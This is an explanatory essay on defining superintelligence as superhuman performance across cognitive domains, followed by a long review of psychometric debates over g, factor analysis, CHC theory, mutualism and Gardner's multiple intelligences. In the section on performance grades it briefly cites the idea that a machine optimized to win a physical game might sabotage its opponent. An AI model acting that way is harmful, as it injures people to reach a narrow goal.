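# Defining superintelligence through a benchmark of superhuman cognitive domains

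## What does it mean to be superhuman in every cognitive domain?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually an artificial one, with abilities far above the human level. The most common definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), covers any mind which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). A cognitive domain here is a class of mental tasks that people group together for testing, such as reasoning or memory.

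Read literally, the definition describes a test in which we list the domains, measure the machine and some people in each, and compare the results. AI researchers already build similar tests, called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Whether a benchmark could determine if a machine is superintelligent depends on several decisions that Bostrom's sentence leaves open, and on how we distinguish one domain from another.

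### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

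Good's definition of ultraintelligence is stronger than his argument requires. To start an intelligence explosion, a machine only has to excel at designing machines. Chalmers made this explicit by restating the argument without a general notion of intelligence. His version needs only one capacity, such as programming ability, that lets systems with more of it build systems with still more. Whether other capacities also grow depends on how closely they correlate with the first, and Chalmers found this easier to believe of the capacity to do science than of the capacity to be happy. A machine could therefore set off the explosion and still fall short of ultraintelligence, so finding out whether it surpasses humans in every domain requires examining its performance in each one.

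*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Each form is suited to different tasks, though Bostrom thought any of them could eventually build the others.

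These forms would score differently on the same test. An ordinary mind running a thousand times faster than normal would get an ordinary score on an untimed exam but beat everybody on a timed one. Bostrom counts such a mind as superintelligent, while Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. Test designers therefore take a side in this dispute when they decide whether to set a time limit.

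The collective form also makes it hard to say what counts as one intellect. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excluded companies and the scientific community on the grounds that they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. The 2014 book admits collectives, but only those that vastly outperform every existing cognitive system. Present-day humanity therefore does not qualify, although as a group it can do a great deal that no individual can.

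### Grades of performance within a domain

"Greatly exceeds" needs some kind of scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, offers five grades for a machine's performance in a single domain:

- **Subhuman:** worse than most people.
- **Par-human:** about as good as most people, with some strengths and some weaknesses.
- **Weakly superhuman:** ahead of most people always, and of everyone most of the time.
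- **Strongly superhuman:** ahead of everyone by a significant margin.
- **Optimal:** as good as it is possible to be.

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in all cognitive domains. The definition needs the "optimal" grade because of games like tic-tac-toe, where a careful child can learn to force a draw against any opponent, including the best possible program. Without that grade, the program would only ever be par-human at tic-tac-toe, and since a superintelligence has to pass in every domain, superintelligence would be impossible by definition.

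Yudkowsky adds that this holds only for tic-tac-toe as an abstract game. In a physical match, a machine strongly optimized to win might sabotage the other player, and so could be superhuman. The grade therefore depends on what the domain includes.

Unlike the other four grades, which compare the machine with people, "optimal" compares it with the best possible performance on the task. That limit may be low, as in tic-tac-toe, or well above human play, as in checkers, where computers reached it in 2007. For most domains nobody knows where the limit is, and some, such as negotiating a treaty, have no perfect score. Yudkowsky has a further standard, efficiency, that does not need such a limit. A machine meets it if no person or group can tell in which direction its estimates are wrong. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but a person should not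 be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low, because the machine will already have taken into account any reason the person has for thinking so.

### Four choices that every definition leaves open

Bostrom's wording has changed over the years. His *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay for the website Edge, came between the 1998 paper and the 2014 book. Chalmers's 2010 paper defines what it calls AI++, and *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by the research group AI Impacts, defines a related term, "superhuman AI". The definitions differ in four respects.

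| Definition | Domains | Reference group | Margin | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | intellectual activities | anyone, "however clever" | "far surpass" | all |
| Bostrom, 1998 | fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills | best human brains | "much smarter" | practically every one |
| Bostrom, 2009 | significant cognitive domains | best human brains | "vastly outperforms" | every one |
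| Chalmers, 2010 | none, a single measure of intelligence | most intelligent human | as large as the gap from that human to a mouse | none needed |
| Bostrom, 2014 | domains "of interest" | "humans" | "greatly exceeds" | virtually all |
| Yudkowsky | cognitive domains | all humans | significant, or else optimal play | all |
| AI Impacts | tasks | human level | "substantially surpass" | human level on virtually all, well beyond it on some |

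None of these definitions comes with a list of domains for a tester to work through. Bostrom's 1998 wording names three fields as examples, and the phrase "of interest" doesn't specify whose interest counts. The choice of domains matters even for something as basic as eyesight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that making out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet it is not at all clear that this belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Excluding eyesight would leave out a large part of human cognition and much of what AI researchers have historically worked on.

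The *reference group* could be average adults, trained professionals, record holders or whole teams. It could also be defined as a percentile of some population. On a stricter reading, if the machine must match the best person at each task, the standard is a composite human who has never existed. AI Impacts acknowledges that, by its definition, a single human brain does not prove that human-level intelligence is possible, since no one brain matches every other brain on every task.

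Chalmers is the most concrete about the margin by which a machine must exceed humans, but even his mouse comparison assumes a single scale on which the mouse, the genius and the machine can all be placed. He concedes that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, such as its logarithm, on which it does not. Test scores have a similar weakness. Someone who answers twice as many quiz questions correctly does not necessarily know twice as much, because the extra questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

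That leaves the *combining rule*. Suppose there are ten domains. Machine A is far ahead of everyone in nine and worse than most people in the tenth. Machine B equals the best people in nine and is far ahead of them in the tenth. Neither is a superintelligence by Bostrom's 2009 wording. A might be one by his 2014 wording, if nine out of ten counts as "virtually all", but B is not. B does count as superhuman AI by the AI Impacts definition.

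Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any choice here is arbitrary. They imagine a complete taxonomy of tasks, a weight for each type, and a formula that combines the results into one number. Model X might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different answer. Their argument seems right for combined scores. It is weaker against a rule that the machine must be far ahead in each domain separately, because that rule needs no weights and doesn't let strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. The verdict would still depend on the list of domains, but if a machine were far ahead on every list anyone seriously proposed, the choice of list wouldn't matter. The arbitrariness is therefore most serious in cases like A and B.

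### Three senses in which domains can be separate

Suppose the list counts reasoning and memory as separate domains. People mean at least three different things by "separate", and much of the argument about whether intelligence is one thing or many comes from confusing these meanings.

The weakest claim behind dividing cognition into domains is that tasks can be sorted into kinds. A school timetable separates history from chemistry in this way, without implying anything about how pupils' brains work. A stronger claim is that people's scores in different domains vary independently, so that knowing how well someone sings barely helps you predict how well they park a car. The strongest is that each domain depends on a separate mechanism, as sight and hearing do, so that a person can lose their hearing and still see as well as before.

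Two abilities can involve different kinds of task, use separate mechanisms, or vary independently, but none of these entails another. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, analysed ten attributes of different car models and found that price, engine size, length, weight, horsepower and several others tended to rise together. An engine and a wheelbase are different parts, and a brochure lists them separately, yet they do not vary independently across models. Vocabulary in Finnish and vocabulary in Welsh are learned by the same memory, and a tester would class both as one kind of task. But the two scores can be unrelated, because how many words someone knows in each language depends mostly on where that person has lived. School subjects are different kinds of task that draw on one memory, while a hybrid car's two motors are separate mechanisms that do the same job of moving the car.

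A benchmark strictly needs only a way to group tasks into domains. A tester can run the tasks and compare the machine with people whether or not the domains match divisions in the brain or statistical patterns in test scores. But whether they match affects how much a tester can learn from the results. If scores in two domains always rise and fall together, testing the second adds almost no information. Knowing which mechanism produces a score would also help in guessing how a system will do on tasks that nobody has tried.

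### One factor from three tests

Most of the evidence on how human abilities divide concerns the independence of scores, which researchers study using correlation and factor analysis. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1, the scores lie exactly on a rising line, so one score determines the other. At 0, there is no linear trend, and below 0, people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

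Suppose a large group of people takes tests in vocabulary, arithmetic and picture puzzles, and people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In this invented example, vocabulary correlates 0.6 with arithmetic and 0.5 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.4 with puzzles. Factor analysis checks whether something unobserved, called a factor, could account for these correlations.

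The simplest model has one factor. When all scores are on a common scale with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance measures how spread out scores are), each person's score on a test is their value on the factor times a fixed number, plus a remainder specific to that test. The fixed number is the test's loading, which in this model equals the test's correlation with the factor (Kenny, 2011, *Single Latent Variable Model*). The remainders are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other. So when we multiply each person's scores on two tests and average over everyone, the remainders cancel out and only the factor's contribution is left. The correlation between two tests is therefore the product of their loadings, as the course notes *Factor Analysis* (2010) show.

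Write V, A and P for the three loadings. Then:

- V × A = 0.6
- V × P = 0.5
- A × P = 0.4

Multiply the first two lines and divide by the third, and A and P drop out, which leaves V². The same trick works for the others, as Brunner (2015), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, shows in general form:

- V² = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75, so V ≈ 0.87
- A² = 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.48, so A ≈ 0.69
- P² = 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33, so P ≈ 0.58

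Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives the correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the fit is exact. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which is 75% for vocabulary, 48% for arithmetic and 33% for puzzles. The average is about 52%.

The perfect fit is no evidence for the model, and it shows much less about the people who took the tests than it seems to, because three equations with three unknowns had to fit. About the only way the model can fail is by producing an impossible loading. With correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, V² would be 1.28, and the factor would have to account for more than all of that test's variance. The analyst also chooses the direction of the factor. Reversing the sign of every loading leaves the correlations the same, so Brunner lets the reader decide whether the factor is mathematical ability or mathematical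 inability.

With a fourth test, there are six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can be wrong. Suppose the new test correlates 0.3 with vocabulary. Its loading must then be 0.3 / 0.87, or about 0.35, so it must correlate 0.24 with arithmetic and 0.20 with puzzles. If its real correlation with puzzles is 0.5, one factor is not enough. Psychologists then add more factors or arrange them in layers, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities.

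Shalizi applied the method to a thousand randomly generated sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance. With six tests, it accounted for 43%. The figure of 52% from three tests is therefore about what one would expect whenever scores correlate positively, even if the correlations are random.

Test scores can correlate without a general ability. Shalizi revives an argument that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made in 1914, and a version of it fits the numbers above. In this version, there are sixteen small abilities, all independent and equally important, and each test score is the sum of ten of them. Vocabulary and arithmetic share six abilities, vocabulary and puzzles share five, and arithmetic and puzzles share four. The correlations are then exactly 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the analyst gets exactly the same factor.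 Yet only one of the sixteen abilities enters into all three tests, and it supplies a tenth of each score. The correlations alone therefore can't show whether the scores come from one general ability or many small ones.

Such results are also hard to carry over to machines, because correlations and factors describe differences within a population. A single AI system that takes the three tests has three scores and no correlations, and we can't infer from a factor found among people how its scores should be related. Chalmers raised the same doubt about general intelligence, arguing that even if it goes along with many other capacities in humans, it need not do so in artificial systems.

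## Do human mental abilities form one ability or several?

For more than a century, psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have nothing in common. They call this pattern the positive manifold. They also agree that scores on some tests correlate more strongly than scores on others. They disagree about whether one general ability produces the positive manifold, and about how many narrower abilities exist alongside it.

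### Spearman's schoolchildren

The British psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared children's school results with their ability to tell apart musical notes, shades of grey and weights. At one preparatory school, he had the boys' rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and he tested their sense of pitch. Every correlation was positive, from 0.40 to 0.83. Sense of pitch correlated more strongly with success in classics (0.66) than with musical talent (0.40).

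If a single factor lies behind all the scores, each correlation is the product of two loadings, as in the three-test example above. So if we divide the correlation of classics with some other subject by the correlation of French with that subject, the other subject's loading cancels out, and the ratio should be the same for every subject. In Spearman's table, the ratio is 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music. That is close to constant, especially since the pitch results came from only 22 boys.

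Spearman also tried to remove the effect of measurement error, which pulls correlations down. Among 24 village children, the ratings of intelligence correlated 0.38 on average with the sensory tests. The ratings correlated 0.55 with each other, and the sensory tests 0.25. Spearman divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 and got slightly more than 1. He concluded that what the ratings had in common was the same as what the sensory tests had in common.

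To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same sequence of bands on a target, so the true correlation between their aims was 1. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the formula corrected this to 1.00. The formula works, then, if its inputs are accurate. No true correlation can exceed 1, so an answer above 1 is a sign that the estimates from 24 children were rough.

One factor did not fully explain even these data. Spearman compared two Latin exercises with two French ones and found that what the Latin pair shared overlapped only 74% with what the French pair shared. He therefore accepted that very similar subjects also share something of their own. For everything else he proposed "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", leaving open whether there was one function or several, which psychologists still argue about.

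### From one factor to three layers

The general factor that analysts extract from a battery of human tests is now called *g*. In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone described similar data without a general factor, using about seven primary abilities such as verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory.

Both descriptions can fit the same numbers. Suppose two vocabulary tests correlate 0.65 with each other, two spatial tests also correlate 0.65, and each vocabulary test correlates 0.33 with each spatial test. One analyst uses a general factor with a loading of 0.7 on all four tests, and a second factor with loadings of 0.4 on the vocabulary tests and −0.4 on the spatial tests. When the factors are independent, we get the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding up the results:

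- Vocabulary with vocabulary: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65
- Vocabulary with spatial: 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.33

Another analyst uses a verbal factor, with loadings of 0.78 on the vocabulary tests and 0.21 on the spatial ones, and a spatial factor with those loadings swapped:

- Vocabulary with vocabulary: 0.78 × 0.78 + 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 0.65
- Vocabulary with spatial: 0.78 × 0.21 + 0.21 × 0.78 ≈ 0.33

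We can't determine from the correlations which analyst is right. Thurstone preferred solutions in which each test depends mainly on a few factors. But if we let those factors correlate, they generally do, and a factor analysis of them produces a general factor again, one level up.

Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, split general ability into *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallized intelligence*, the knowledge and skill that people build up, partly by applying their fluid intelligence to learning. John Horn later added more broad abilities, including processing speed and short-term memory, and rejected g. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets for his book *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arranged the results in three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. According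 to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, Horn and Carroll used different methods but arrived at essentially the same eight to ten broad abilities.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, merges these schemes. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock proposed the label to Horn and Carroll in 1999 to give teams working on two commercial intelligence tests a common vocabulary. Horn and Carroll still disagreed about g, and both came to dislike the impression it gave that they had settled the matter. McGrew, who worked with both, now recommends the plural "CHC theories".

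A typical current version, in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, has about eight broad abilities:

- comprehension–knowledge, which is close to Cattell's crystallized intelligence
- fluid reasoning
- working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it
- learning efficiency
- retrieval fluency, or how easily a person calls up what they know
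- visual processing
- auditory processing
- processing speed

Below these are more than 80 narrow abilities, such as deduction and vocabulary. Some CHC experts now count as many as 20 broad abilities.

### How much g accounts for

A common measure of g's share of a test battery is the variance captured by the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this component typically captures 40–60% of the variance in human data. That share is less striking than it sounds, because Shalizi got similar figures from random correlations.

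Agreement between batteries is more impressive. If g depended on the choice of tests, different batteries should give different g factors. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave three batteries, totalling 42 tests, to 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their relatives and spouses. Separate teams had developed the batteries. One emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, for example, while another emphasised nonverbal reasoning and picturing patterns. The correlations between the three g factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

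*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the exercise with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen, using many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The correlations between g factors were at least 0.95, except for those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest was 0.77. That test contains only four tasks, all similar pattern-completion puzzles. g seems to be much the same from one battery to another as long as each battery is reasonably varied.

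Johnson and colleagues estimated that g accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability. They did not treat the rest as noise, and found that much of it was measurable and appeared in more than one test battery.

### Are the broad abilities real divisions?

The same experiment supports the middle layer of CHC. When Johnson and colleagues removed the broad abilities from their model and kept only a g factor for each battery, the model fitted significantly worse. Tests from different batteries also shared variance that the model had not accounted for, which they attributed to factors such as numerical facility, memory span, processing speed and word knowledge. Since the batteries had separate designers, this is decent evidence that such groupings don't just reflect how one publisher classified its tests.

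Some of the other evidence for CHC is circular. Test authors designed the Woodcock-Johnson batteries around the theory, and researchers then used scores from those batteries to confirm it. McGrew, who helped write them, accepts the criticism for the early years but thinks later work has made it out of date. He cites an analysis of six batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests.

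The exact boundaries are less certain. When McGrew analysed the scores of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests, whether processing speed was one domain or two depended on the model. One model separated speed on academic tasks from speed on other mental tasks. In another model of the same data, these two kinds of speed were negatively correlated, which makes little sense, so McGrew merged them.

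The broad abilities also overlap heavily with g. In McGrew's hierarchical model, where g influences the broad abilities and these influence the tests, six of the broad abilities had loadings on g between 0.83 and 0.89. The square of each loading gives the share of the ability's variance that g accounts for, which is 69–79% for these six. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on comprehension–knowledge, which has a loading of 0.89 on g, then about 51% of the test's variance comes from g, 13% from the part of comprehension–knowledge independent of g, and 36% from neither.

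In 2019, the psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom used remainders like that 13% to challenge CHC. They argued that the broad abilities add too little reliable information beyond g to be worth interpreting. On this view, a child's separate scores for memory, reasoning and speed each mostly measure g, so a school psychologist should rely on the overall score.

McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, object to the method behind this conclusion. Canivez and his collaborators favour *bifactor* models, in which g acts directly on every test and the broad abilities account only for the correlation that remains. Using such a model means assuming from the start that g is dominant, so the broad abilities can be expected to look small. In studies using hierarchical models, some broad abilities help predict children's reading,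 writing and mathematics even after g is taken into account.

McGrew and colleagues also tried an analysis without g. They took scores from people aged 9 to 19 on the fourth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery and calculated how strongly each pair of measures was related when all the others were held constant. The resulting network supported the main CHC abilities, which shows that we can recover the groupings without assuming a general factor. It isn't independent confirmation, though, because it is another way of describing correlations from a battery that CHC theorists designed.

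Neither side has said how much extra information would be enough, and McGrew and colleagues acknowledge that this is unresolved. I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. Canivez and Youngstrom's point matters a great deal to someone writing a child's report, where a small and unreliable difference could lead to the wrong help. But it is not a reason to think that memory and vocabulary are the same ability.

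### Summary or cause?

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two interpretations of g, using a comparison like this one. On the *reflective* interpretation, g is a real property of a person that causes their scores. It is like the temperature that a factor analysis would find behind the readings of several thermometers in different places. On the *formative* interpretation, g is like a stock market index, which summarises many numbers that tend to rise and fall together but doesn't make any company succeed.

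Factor analysis gives the same output whether or not the general factor, g, reflects a real ability. Carroll thought g might well have a biological basis, but McGrew points out that he also conceded it could be "merely a mathematical artifact". Even a real cause of differences between people need not be the mechanism by which they perform a task. For example, differences in training may account for much of the variation in chess skill, but they explain little about how anybody chooses a move.

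If g is only a summary, something else has to produce the positive manifold. There are three main proposals.

Thomson's **sampling theory** says that scores correlate because tests share small processes. It can also explain why different batteries agree about g. Suppose every test draws at random on the same large pool of processes. Two tests from different batteries then overlap, on average, as much as two tests from the same battery. With these equal correlations, Spearman's formula gives a correlation of 1 between the batteries' g factors, even though the pool contains no general ability. Sampling theory would therefore also predict the near-perfect correlations in *Just one g*.

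**Mutualism** explains the correlations through development. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed that abilities start out independent and become correlated because growth in one promotes growth in others. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, for instance, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. The researchers borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

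dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of one ability, such as vocabulary, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The number aᵢ sets the pace of growth. Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach on its own, which depends on the person's genes and environment.

The first term, aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ), describes growth without outside help. While xᵢ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth speeds up as the ability increases. As xᵢ approaches Kᵢ, the bracket shrinks towards 0 and the ability levels off, which gives an S-shaped curve.

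The second term adds the help from other abilities. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of ability j's effect on ability i, and Σⱼ means we add up these effects over all the other abilities. A stronger xⱼ gives more help.

Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and rearranging, we get:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it receives from the others. If someone's limits are 100 for vocabulary and 50 for reasoning, and each ability raises the other by 0.2 times its own level, vocabulary settles at about 115 and reasoning at about 73. Reasoning gains more because vocabulary is the stronger ability.

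Across many people, this is enough to make abilities correlate even when their limits are independent. If the limits are also equally variable, two abilities with effects of 0.2 on each other correlate 0.38. Weaker effects are enough when there are more abilities. With effects of 0.08, two abilities correlate only 0.16, but if ten abilities all affect each other by that amount, every pair correlates 0.58. The 2017 paper adds that the effects can be sparse, and some can even be negative.

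**Process overlap theory**, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway introduced in 2016, is similar to sampling theory but more structured. Thomson treated all the small processes alike, while Kovacs and Conway distinguish executive processes, such as controlling attention, from processes specific to one domain, such as handling words or shapes. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that executive processes produce most of the overlap between tests because tests in every domain require them.

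The theory also treats executive processes as a bottleneck. Suppose a spatial puzzle requires both an executive step, which someone gets right half the time, and a spatial step, which they get right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the person solves the puzzle 45% of the time, and even perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 50%. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index of several specific abilities, not a measure of a general one.

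### Evidence that could separate the explanations

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | one property affects every test | improving that property improves every kind of performance |
| Sampling | tests share small processes | tests with no shared processes do not correlate |
| Mutualism | abilities promote each other's growth | a high level of one ability predicts later gains in another |
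| Process overlap | tests share executive processes | tests that rely heavily on executive processes have the strongest links to other tests |

How well a model fits the correlations between abilities at one point in time won't settle whether they form one ability or several. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a mutualism model in which all the effects are equal implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so other evidence is needed to distinguish them.

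Mutualism has some support from how people's abilities develop over time. People with better vocabulary scores go on to make larger gains in matrix reasoning, which involves completing a pattern of shapes, and people with better matrix reasoning scores go on to make larger gains in vocabulary. This would not be expected if a general ability simply raised both scores. However, the result covers only one pair of abilities, and an unmeasured factor such as good schooling might contribute to both gains.

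The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that g is stable from about age three, whereas under mutualism the correlations between abilities should grow during childhood. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan reply that Gignac's main premise is wrong.

Sampling theory is harder to test because nobody seems able to build a test that uses only one process. Its critics Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed to correlations that seem to contradict it. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating one backwards look similar but often correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate strongly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. A more basic problem is that the objection depends on knowing which processes each task uses, since tasks can look alike and still use different ones.

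The best evidence here for process overlap theory is the network analysis by McGrew and colleagues, in which working memory and attention control seemed to be central. But a mutualism network could also have working memory at its centre. In *Just one g*, the three vocabulary tests had higher loadings on g (0.81 or 0.82) than Raven's Progressive Matrices (0.67), a reasoning test reputed to be one of the best measures of g. The Raven test was untimed, which may have affected its loading. Still, tests of acquired knowledge also had some of the highest loadings in McGrew's 46-test analysis, which is a difficulty for any theory that makes reasoning or executive control central to g. Mutualism can accommodate this more easily, because many other abilities help to build knowledge.

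Those who regard g as a cause have suggested that it is mental energy, processing speed or working memory, among other things, but they have not reached agreement. Attempts to raise general ability through training have mostly failed, which could equally mean that there is no such ability or that it exists and is hard to change.

These explanations can be true together. Van der Maas and colleagues' model combines shared processes, mutual growth and a central role for working memory. The positive manifold can now be explained without a general cause, though the evidence does not rule one out.

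### How far test scores support a list of domains

Human test data support sorting tasks into kinds better than they support the other two senses of "separate" in the previous section. Scores on different vocabulary tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on spatial tests, and similar groupings appear in test batteries by different designers. These groupings are a good reason to measure memory, reasoning and processing speed separately, and to be wary of reporting only an average.

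The data do not support the idea that domains vary independently, at least among people. The general factor, g, accounts for more than two-thirds of the variance in several broad abilities, so a person's score in one of them is a fairly good guide to their scores in the others. The data also do not establish that the domains have separate mechanisms. Carroll thought that factor analysis was most useful in a negative sense, because uncorrelated scores probably come from different processes, while concluding that correlated scores come from the same processes requires much more caution.

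Factor analysis can't show whether a list of domains is complete, either, because it can only group the tests that researchers chose to include. One battery in *Just one g* produced no spatial factor because it had only one clearly spatial test. Another had only two verbal tests and produced no verbal factor. To save time, the researchers left out tests of auditory ability, originality and drawing. They also dropped a test of aesthetic judgment because they did not consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability. Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg, who each proposed that there are several kinds of intelligence, think conventional tests leave out much more.

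## Are there several independent intelligences?

The psychologists Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg defend the best-known theories that people have several distinct intelligences and no single general one that matters most. Both argue that conventional tests omit important abilities that are largely independent of the general factor, g.

Either claim could be true without the other. If skill at reading emotions correlated 0.7 with g, it would not be independent, since g would account for 49% of its variance. But people with the same g would still differ in that skill about 70% as much as people in general do, and a battery without it would miss those differences. Conversely, the ability to wiggle one's ears may have nothing to do with g, but that is no reason to add it to an intelligence test.

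### Gardner's eight intelligences

Gardner started from the observation that people who excel at chess, music, athletics, politics or business have abilities that a theory of intelligence should cover. His book *Frames of Mind* (1983) proposed seven intelligences, and he added the naturalist one in the mid-1990s. Davis, Christodoulou and Seider (2011), in *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, writing with Gardner, describe them roughly as follows:

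- **Linguistic:** understanding and producing spoken and written language
- **Logical-mathematical:** calculating, proving things and solving abstract problems
- **Spatial:** recognising and manipulating spatial images
- **Musical:** producing, remembering and making sense of patterns of sound
- **Bodily-kinesthetic:** using one's body to solve problems or make things
- **Naturalist:** telling apart plants, animals and weather formations
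- **Interpersonal:** understanding other people's moods, desires and intentions
- **Intrapersonal:** understanding one's own

In Gardner's view, modern schools value and test only the linguistic and logical-mathematical ones.

Gardner uses eight criteria to decide whether an ability belongs on the list. Some people, such as prodigies, autistic savants or stroke patients, should have far more or far less of it than their other abilities would suggest. It should have its own representation in the brain, its own path of development, and some basis in evolution, with earlier forms in other species. It should have a core set of mental operations for handling its kind of information, and people should be able to express it in symbols, such as writing or musical notation. Experiments should be able to distinguish it from the other intelligences, and results from mental tests should support it.

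The main advantage of this approach is that, unlike factor analysis, it doesn't depend on existing tests. Evidence from prodigies or patients could reveal a musical ability even if no test measured it. Davis and colleagues also see strong evidence for a distinct interpersonal intelligence in studies of how children come to understand other minds and of patients who lose their social judgment.

Each intelligence deals with a particular kind of content. Gardner therefore rejects attention as a candidate, because people need it for every kind. He also doubts that memory is one ability, since memory for language can be separate from memory for music or shapes. He rejects other candidates, such as cooking, because he can explain them as combinations of intelligences. A cook uses linguistic intelligence to read the recipe, logical-mathematical intelligence to adjust the quantities and bodily-kinesthetic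 intelligence to chop the vegetables.

The criteria leave a lot to judgment. John White, a critic of the theory, argued in 2006 that a psychologist with a different background would have chosen different criteria and found different intelligences. Davis and colleagues defend the process as systematic but accept that it is somewhat subjective. RIOT IQ's *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind*, an article on an intelligence-test vendor's website, praises Gardner's description of how children's language develops but points out that this evidence could also fit many other theories.

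Gardner's count of eight intelligences is partly a matter of convenience. He thinks the intelligences probably divide into separate abilities, such as rhythm, harmony, melody and timbre within musical intelligence. Davis and colleagues object to listing all these abilities because the list would become unwieldy and hard for teachers to use.

### Do Gardner's intelligences vary independently?

For the thesis *Beyond g*, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability. Most domains included nonverbal measures, which should reduce the advantage of being good with words. The thesis has the same title as a 2006 article by Visser, Ashton and Vernon.

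If the intelligences were independent, tests from different domains would be roughly uncorrelated. Visser instead found a positive manifold and a large general factor. A mathematical reasoning test and, more surprisingly, a classification task from the naturalist domain had the highest loadings on that factor. Every test of a purely cognitive ability correlated with general ability. The 2006 article classed five of Gardner's intelligences as purely cognitive: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal.

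The musical and bodily-kinesthetic tests did not correlate significantly with general ability, and neither did one of the intrapersonal tests. With 200 people, a true correlation of 0.1 would usually go undetected, so weak correlations may still exist. Gardner's claim of independence is therefore best supported for abilities that many people would not call intelligence. Visser, Ashton and Vernon classed bodily-kinesthetic ability as motor and musical ability as partly sensory. Someone who believes in g can classify these abilities as talents instead of intelligences. But if the reason for excluding them is that they don't correlate with g, then finding that all the remaining abilities correlate with g is not a discovery.

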